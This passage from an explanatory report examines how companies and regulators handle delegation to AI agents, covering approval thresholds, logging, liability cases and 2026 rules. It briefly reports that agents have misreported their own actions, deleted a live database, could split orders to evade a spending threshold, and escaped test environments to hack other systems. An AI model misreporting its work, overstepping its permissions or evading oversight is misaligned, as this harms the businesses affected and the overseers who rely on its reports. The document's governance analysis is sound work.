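Unlike customers, the law can bind all competitors at once. If a rule required both carton makers to keep requiring their managers' approval, each would be back at $10 million. This seems to me the best reply to the competitive argument, because such a rule removes the penalty for caution. The reply is weaker where competitors operate from countries without the rule, or where officials depend on the same AI systems to understand the industry they regulate.

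Shareholders have good reason to object when an agent could lose $5 million in one transfer. Their interests protect the public less well when someone else bears the loss. The owners of a petrol station gain from higher margins, so they have little reason to investigate the cause. Share ownership may also keep people wealthy without giving them much say, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe.

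People may remain worth employing. A company that makes better decisions with experienced managers has a commercial reason to keep them, and doing so won't put it at a competitive disadvantage. This argument is strong today because current models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. It gets weaker with each task that models learn to do well. Managers who stop making decisions may also lose the skill to judge an agent's work, which would make the argument fail sooner.

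The competitive pressure to delegate seems real for routine decisions, but a permanent loss of human influence would require many further steps that nobody has observed. The petrol station case shows that delegation by several companies can change a market in a way that delegation by one does not, but it doesn't show that people were unable to reverse the change.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited anonymous sources for a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety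 are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, which told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

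Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), reported that he distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, however efficient the alternative. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

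Those remarks are compatible with his denial if "turning over" a safety-critical case means letting AI drive the car. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, because they talk about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. These companies all sell agents that replace human decisions and have a commercial reason to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of how they will act.

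Amodei's distinction is useful for a single decision but harder to apply to many at once. An agent that assesses one loan application is completing a task. But if every bank uses such agents, the agents largely determine who can buy a house, even though no one voted to let AI govern the housing market. Similarly, each petrol station had delegated only the setting of its own prices.

The boundary is also blurred at AI companies. Amodei accepts that AI can write software on its own, but wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps build the next generation of AI, because its abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control them. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Much of that code presumably goes into building the next model, and a company that slowed down to check it more carefully would risk falling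 behind its competitors.

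## Company rules, official guidance and law

A company with a purchasing agent has to decide which orders need a signature, who reads the records and who can switch the agent off. This is a narrower problem than the one executives argued about in November, which was human control in society as a whole. Four documents from 2026 offer advice on these decisions, though they are written for different readers and none is law.

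### Four documents for different readers

In its April account of trustworthy agents, Anthropic says it trains Claude on deliberately ambiguous tasks and rewards it for pausing to ask instead of assuming. Customers decide which tools, data and permissions an agent gets. Anthropic concedes that customers can't easily compare products, because there is no rigorous standard test of how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they admit uncertainty. Each developer tests in its own way, and nobody independently verifies the results.

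Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, sets out how models should behave. The 37-page document should guide development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it a constitution of sorts for future models. The code's central ranking puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

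That last rule addresses a real cause of harm, but a model can follow it only when it detects that a rule applies. An agent that wipes a live database by running routine tests may not detect this. The code also binds only Microsoft's own models, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, so it does nothing for a company that runs another developer's model on Microsoft's cloud.

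In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes that companies treat every model as a possible insider risk. The term normally refers to employees or contractors whose legitimate access lets them do damage, whether by mistake or because someone has bribed or tricked them. Companies already manage this risk by checking identities, limiting privileges and logging activity. Nadella wants the same controls for models, kept outside the model so that it can't alter them. He traces this to a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

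The most detailed advice for companies that use agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA published it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

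| Document | Who it is for | What it mainly relies on | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account | Users of Anthropic's products | A model trained to ask, plus permissions for each action | They approve single actions or a whole plan, and can intervene |
| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's own future models | A model trained to put human control first | They can shut the model down |
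| Nadella's post | Any company that uses models | Controls the model can't reach | An authorised person can stop a model mid-task |
| IMDA's framework | Companies that deploy agents | Limits set before deployment, and named responsibilities | They approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |

The documents differ most on how far to trust the model. Nadella thinks a system is most trustworthy when its owner has to trust the model least, while Anthropic works hard to make the model worth trusting. Their positions are closer than they seem, since Anthropic also tells customers that no single defence is enough. Each company's emphasis suits its business, as Anthropic sells models and Microsoft sells the layers around them, including an identity system for agents that IMDA lists as an example.

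### Limits outside the model

In its framework, IMDA prefers fixed limits to written instructions wherever a company can define the risk precisely. If an agent must not use a tool, the company should make the tool unavailable instead of telling the agent not to use it. IMDA suggests using a model to detect risks that are hard to define by rule, such as offensive wording in an email.

The framework's best example is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources digitally signs an authorisation specifying which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and a limit on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives reference codes in place of salaries and bank account numbers,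 so an attacker who tricks it can't extract the real data. An agent that buys cartons could work the same way, because it doesn't need the company's card number to choose a supplier.

Dayos, a Singaporean automation company, sorts the requests its IT department receives by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but Dayos looks wrong to put "access requests" in the lowest tier, as fully reversible, because someone may already have read a file by the time the company withdraws their access. The check in that tier is also weak, because the user who made the request confirms the agent's solution, and reviewers sample these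 cases only every two weeks.

Another case in the framework fits poorly with its advice to give agents the least access they need. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents around the clock and designed the system to have as much information as possible. That helps the agents coordinate, for example by warning engineers about a planned marketing campaign, but a single compromised agent could expose a great deal of information. The companies described their own systems in these cases, and none reported how often the safeguards failed.

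Every agent also needs an owner. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a user, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping a central list of all agents. A supervising agent can't be held responsible for a loss, so the chain of ownership should end with a person. Nadella repeated his proposal in Sydney in November, and Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compared it with how organisations handle signing rights. An analyst doesn't get authority over the company's bank account just by being brilliant, and an auditor can look up who has that authority. Neely suspects that most companies have no such register for their AI.

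The logs should come from the tools and payment systems, since agents have misreported their own actions. Nadella asks for tamper-proof, readable evidence of every meaningful action, enough to reconstruct an outcome without the model's account. He also wants models to show their reasoning in words people can follow, though he accepts that the words may not match what the model did. A useful log of a purchase would record the quotes the agent found, the order it sent, the amount, the rule that allowed the purchase and the name of anyone who approved it.

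A company can't rely on a manual off switch alone to stop an agent. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for a person to intervene, so a company also needs automatic limits, such as a cap on actions per minute. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is available. The off switch should cancel the agent's passwords and payment rights, which works even if the model doesn't respond to a command to stop. Someone then has to check what the agent left unfinished, such as an order that a supplier may already be packing but the company no longer intends to pay for.

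### A spending policy for the carton buyer

In this hypothetical example, the agent now does all the department's routine buying, about 500 orders a month, worth $400,000 in total. The figures are invented, but most purchasing departments would recognise the pattern of many small orders and a few large ones.

| Order value | Orders per month | Average order | Monthly total | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
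| Under $500 | 400 | $200 | $80,000 | The agent orders alone, from approved suppliers |
| $500 to $5,000 | 80 | $1,500 | $120,000 | A buyer approves each order |
| Over $5,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 | The agent drafts; a buyer places the order |

With an approval threshold of $500, people decide on 100 orders a month, about five per working day, and those orders account for 80% of the money. At four minutes each, the decisions take less than seven hours a month. Reviewing every order would take more than 33 hours and cover only an additional 20% of the money.

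The 2,000 cartons cost about $2,700, so that order goes to a buyer. The request should fit on a phone screen and give the size, the total with delivery, the supplier and the last date for free cancellation. It should also show the two next-best quotes, so that the buyer isn't judging only the option the agent chose.

A threshold also creates an incentive to stay under it. An agent that has to get the cartons by Friday may find that small orders go through faster and place six orders of $450, even if it doesn't intend to evade the threshold. Employees have long done the same. The payment system should therefore add up a week's orders to the same supplier before applying the threshold.

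The small orders need their own cap. They average $4,000 per working day, so a daily cap of $6,000 leaves room for busy days. The company can lose at most the cap multiplied by the number of working days before someone notices a problem. That is $6,000 if a buyer checks the log each evening, but $120,000 if nobody checks it until the end of a month with 20 working days. A monthly cap of $90,000 would lower the second figure, but checking the log each evening would lower it further.

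Some actions need a check whatever the amount. If a supplier's bank details change, someone in accounts should phone the supplier on a number already on file, even for a $40 invoice, because larger payments will later go to the same account. A spending cap also won't stop an agent from emailing a supplier an offer of three years of exclusive business, because sending the offer spends no money. The company could let the agent send quote requests from a template and hold back any message that mentions exclusivity, contract length or future volume, though this filter will miss some promises.

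Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, which is IMDA's general rule of thumb for permissions. If the buyer who owns the agent may sign for up to $5,000, the agent's limit can't be $10,000.

### Do people catch errors when they approve everything?

Approval steps protect a company only if the people approving actions read the requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic argues that people stop reading requests when they have to approve every action. It says its programming agent originally asked before running commands or changing files, and users got tired of clicking. They could confine the agent to a sealed-off area of the computer, which is safe but needs new settings for each new ability, or turn off permission requests altogether, which is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode, in which software reviews the actions, is meant to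 be a practical compromise.

According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users were approving 93% of requests when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and the share had risen to 97% by August. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provides stronger evidence. People refused fewer than one in seven of the planted commands, while the automatic check blocked most of them.

The second half of the argument is that people do pay attention when the question is worth their time. Users reject far more plans than single requests, but they may reject a plan simply because they don't like it, so this doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous ones.

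In purchasing, this is a strong argument against asking a buyer to approve each web search, but a much weaker one against asking them to approve payments. The automatic check looked for destructive commands, which have a recognisable form, whereas a forged invoice for $4,000 looks just like a real one. Programmers can also reverse most changes to a file. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses the automatic check for all his own coding but goes back to approving each action when the agent reviews a colleague's work, apparently because a mistake there would affect someone else.

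Large companies must decide for themselves whether to use auto mode, which remains optional on Anthropic's enterprise plan and on the cloud platforms that resell its models. Anthropic reports that users on team and enterprise plans who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. The keenest programmers may have adopted it first, so auto mode probably did not cause all of that gain.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images, a task a little like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The result suggests that rarity alone makes people miss things, though reading an order is a different task from searching an image. If the effect also applies there, a reviewer could miss a larger share of an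 agent's errors as the agent becomes more reliable and makes fewer of them.

IMDA suggests watching for this by tracking how often reviewers reject or change something and how long they take. A buyer who approves a $4,900 order in two seconds hasn't read it. The rejection rate is harder to interpret. If 1% of orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of all orders, but so can a reviewer who misses almost every wrong order and occasionally rejects a good one.

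A company can learn more by planting errors, as Anthropic did. The department might slip five false orders a month among the 100 that need approval, with the payment system set to stop them even if the buyer approves them. If the buyer catches 5 of the 15 in a quarter, the true detection rate is probably between 12% and 62%. That range is wide, but even its top is below the 80% that a manager might have assumed when deciding that approval was enough. Learning this from the real errors, which occur about once a month, would take years.

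The framework also suggests that companies make approvers write a reason before they accept a high-risk action, train them in the mistakes that agents tend to make, and make sure they know the subject. Someone who has never bought packaging, for example, won't see that a carton is too weak for its load. These measures are cheap, but the framework offers no evidence on how well they work.

### Who answers for what an agent says and buys

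A company is generally responsible for AI errors it fails to catch. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay.

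Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The legal basis for the ruling was negligent misrepresentation, though people often describe it as holding a company to its chatbot's promise. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A company that tests its chatbot carefully might therefore have a better defence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary enough that many would probably agree with it.

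Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two companies' software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If the agent orders 20,000 cartons instead of 2,000, the company may owe about $27,000, unless the supplier knew or should have known that the order was a mistake.

It is hard to decide what someone knew when software acted for them. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerned trading programs that exchanged cryptocurrencies at roughly 250 times the market price after a fault. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the trader who profited knew of the mistake, the majority looked at what the trader's programmer had in mind when he wrote the software, because the program could only do what he had written. That reasoning fits a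 language-model agent poorly, because nobody has programmed its response to a particular email.

A limit that is written down but not enforced by software may not protect the company from a supplier's claim for payment. If the company lets an agent negotiate and place orders from a company address, the supplier can reasonably assume that the agent has the authority to do so. An internal memo capping unapproved orders at $500 may determine which employee is blamed for a larger order, but the company will probably still have to pay for it. This is another reason to have the ordering system enforce the cap.

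Some American states have barred the defence that the AI acted alone. Under a 2024 Utah law, a company accused of breaking certain consumer protection rules can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement or did the act. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is broader. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and forbids the argument that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and the injured party still has to prove the rest of the case.

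California's rule applies to both developers and users but doesn't settle how they share a loss, which is mostly left to contracts. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which is separate from the similarly named draft for its models, forms part of its agreements with customers. It requires them to put strong technical controls on their applications, including on autonomous decisions and actions. A customer that skips those controls may be in breach of contract even if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes new chapters in the company's internal standard that separate the duties of developers from those of deployers.

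IMDA advises buyers to look for contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the project if there are gaps. A company that uses an AI agent to buy cartons, but has no performance guarantee from the agent's vendor, could restrict the agent to comparing quotes.

European law will make some claims against developers easier. For products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it wouldn't compensate a company that overpaid for cartons.

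### What directors can't hand over

Directors may delegate a great deal of work but are still legally expected to supervise it. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Kazakhstan has the same requirement, which is why the vote for SKAI caused trouble there. A board that follows an AI system's advice without giving it a seat avoids that problem but faces a less obvious one.

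Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from an outside "person" whose expertise they reasonably trust. An AI system is neither an officer nor a person, but the rule probably still protects directors who rely on an AI analysis that the finance chief has checked and presented as their own work. Protection is less certain for a director who consults a chatbot directly before voting on an acquisition.

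In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court held that relying on managers and auditors did not excuse the directors of the Centro property group, who had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The court said the directors should have read the accounts themselves and applied what they already knew about the company's debts. AI summaries of board papers also tempt directors to skip the full text, and a summary can leave out the line that a careful director would have questioned.

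Boards also have to oversee the agents used lower in the company. Under Delaware's *Caremark* decision (1996) and the cases that followed it, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and must respond to the warnings it produces. If agents could spend large sums or make promises to thousands of customers, a board that had never asked for a report on them would be at risk of liability. But shareholders would have to prove bad faith, which is hard. Directors would rarely have to pay personally for one expensive mistake by an agent, because the company would bear the loss. The law therefore gives boards more reason to set up a reporting system than to make sure it works well.

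### Regulators have concentrated on developers

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an article The Next Web published that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The Commission may soon test these powers for the first time. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

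The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could fail before it reaches a finding, because the AI Act exempts some research. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) cites lawyers who argue that the exemption covers the kind of testing under investigation. If they are right, a developer could escape the Act for harm that an agent does to someone else's system during a test, but not for the same harm after release.

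The Act also imposes duties on companies that use AI, depending on what they use it for. Its "high-risk" list includes hiring, dismissal and judging an individual's creditworthiness. Buying cartons isn't on the list, but an agent like Luna, which interviewed applicants and recommended a dismissal, would probably count as high-risk. Companies that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

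In the United States, the nearest deadlines are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. The deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. A company that missed them would break no law, but it would suffer embarrassment and perhaps political trouble.

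Congress is considering much stronger rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Two rival proposals are also pending, and none of the three would override stronger state laws.

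Under the liability clause, a supplier that lost money because a carton agent invented a quote could bring a claim against the model's developer as well as the company that deployed the agent. Developers would then have a reason to restrict what customers can do with their models. They might also have to pay for losses caused by some customers' reckless permissions, unless the final text divides responsibility between developer and customer.

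| Rule | Who has duties | Force on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Binding; the Commission can enforce it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers and companies that use the systems | In the Act; the Commission has proposed a delay |
| White House accord | Six companies, mostly AI developers | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Mainly developers | Discussion draft |
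| California's AB 316 | Developers and companies that use AI | Binding |
| Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* | Microsoft's customers | Binding by contract |
| Microsoft's draft humanist code | Microsoft, for its own models | Voluntary; still a draft |
| IMDA's framework | Companies that use agents | Voluntary |

None of the binding rules in the table specifies when an ordinary company must have a person approve a payment. Voluntary guidance may still affect how a court rules. The tribunal in Moffatt's case asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. A judge who asks the same about a purchasing agent will want to know what careful companies do, and IMDA's framework is a public record of those practices. A company that gave its agent a card with no spending limit and kept no logs would have to explain why it ignored precautions that a government had published and its competitors had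 adopted.
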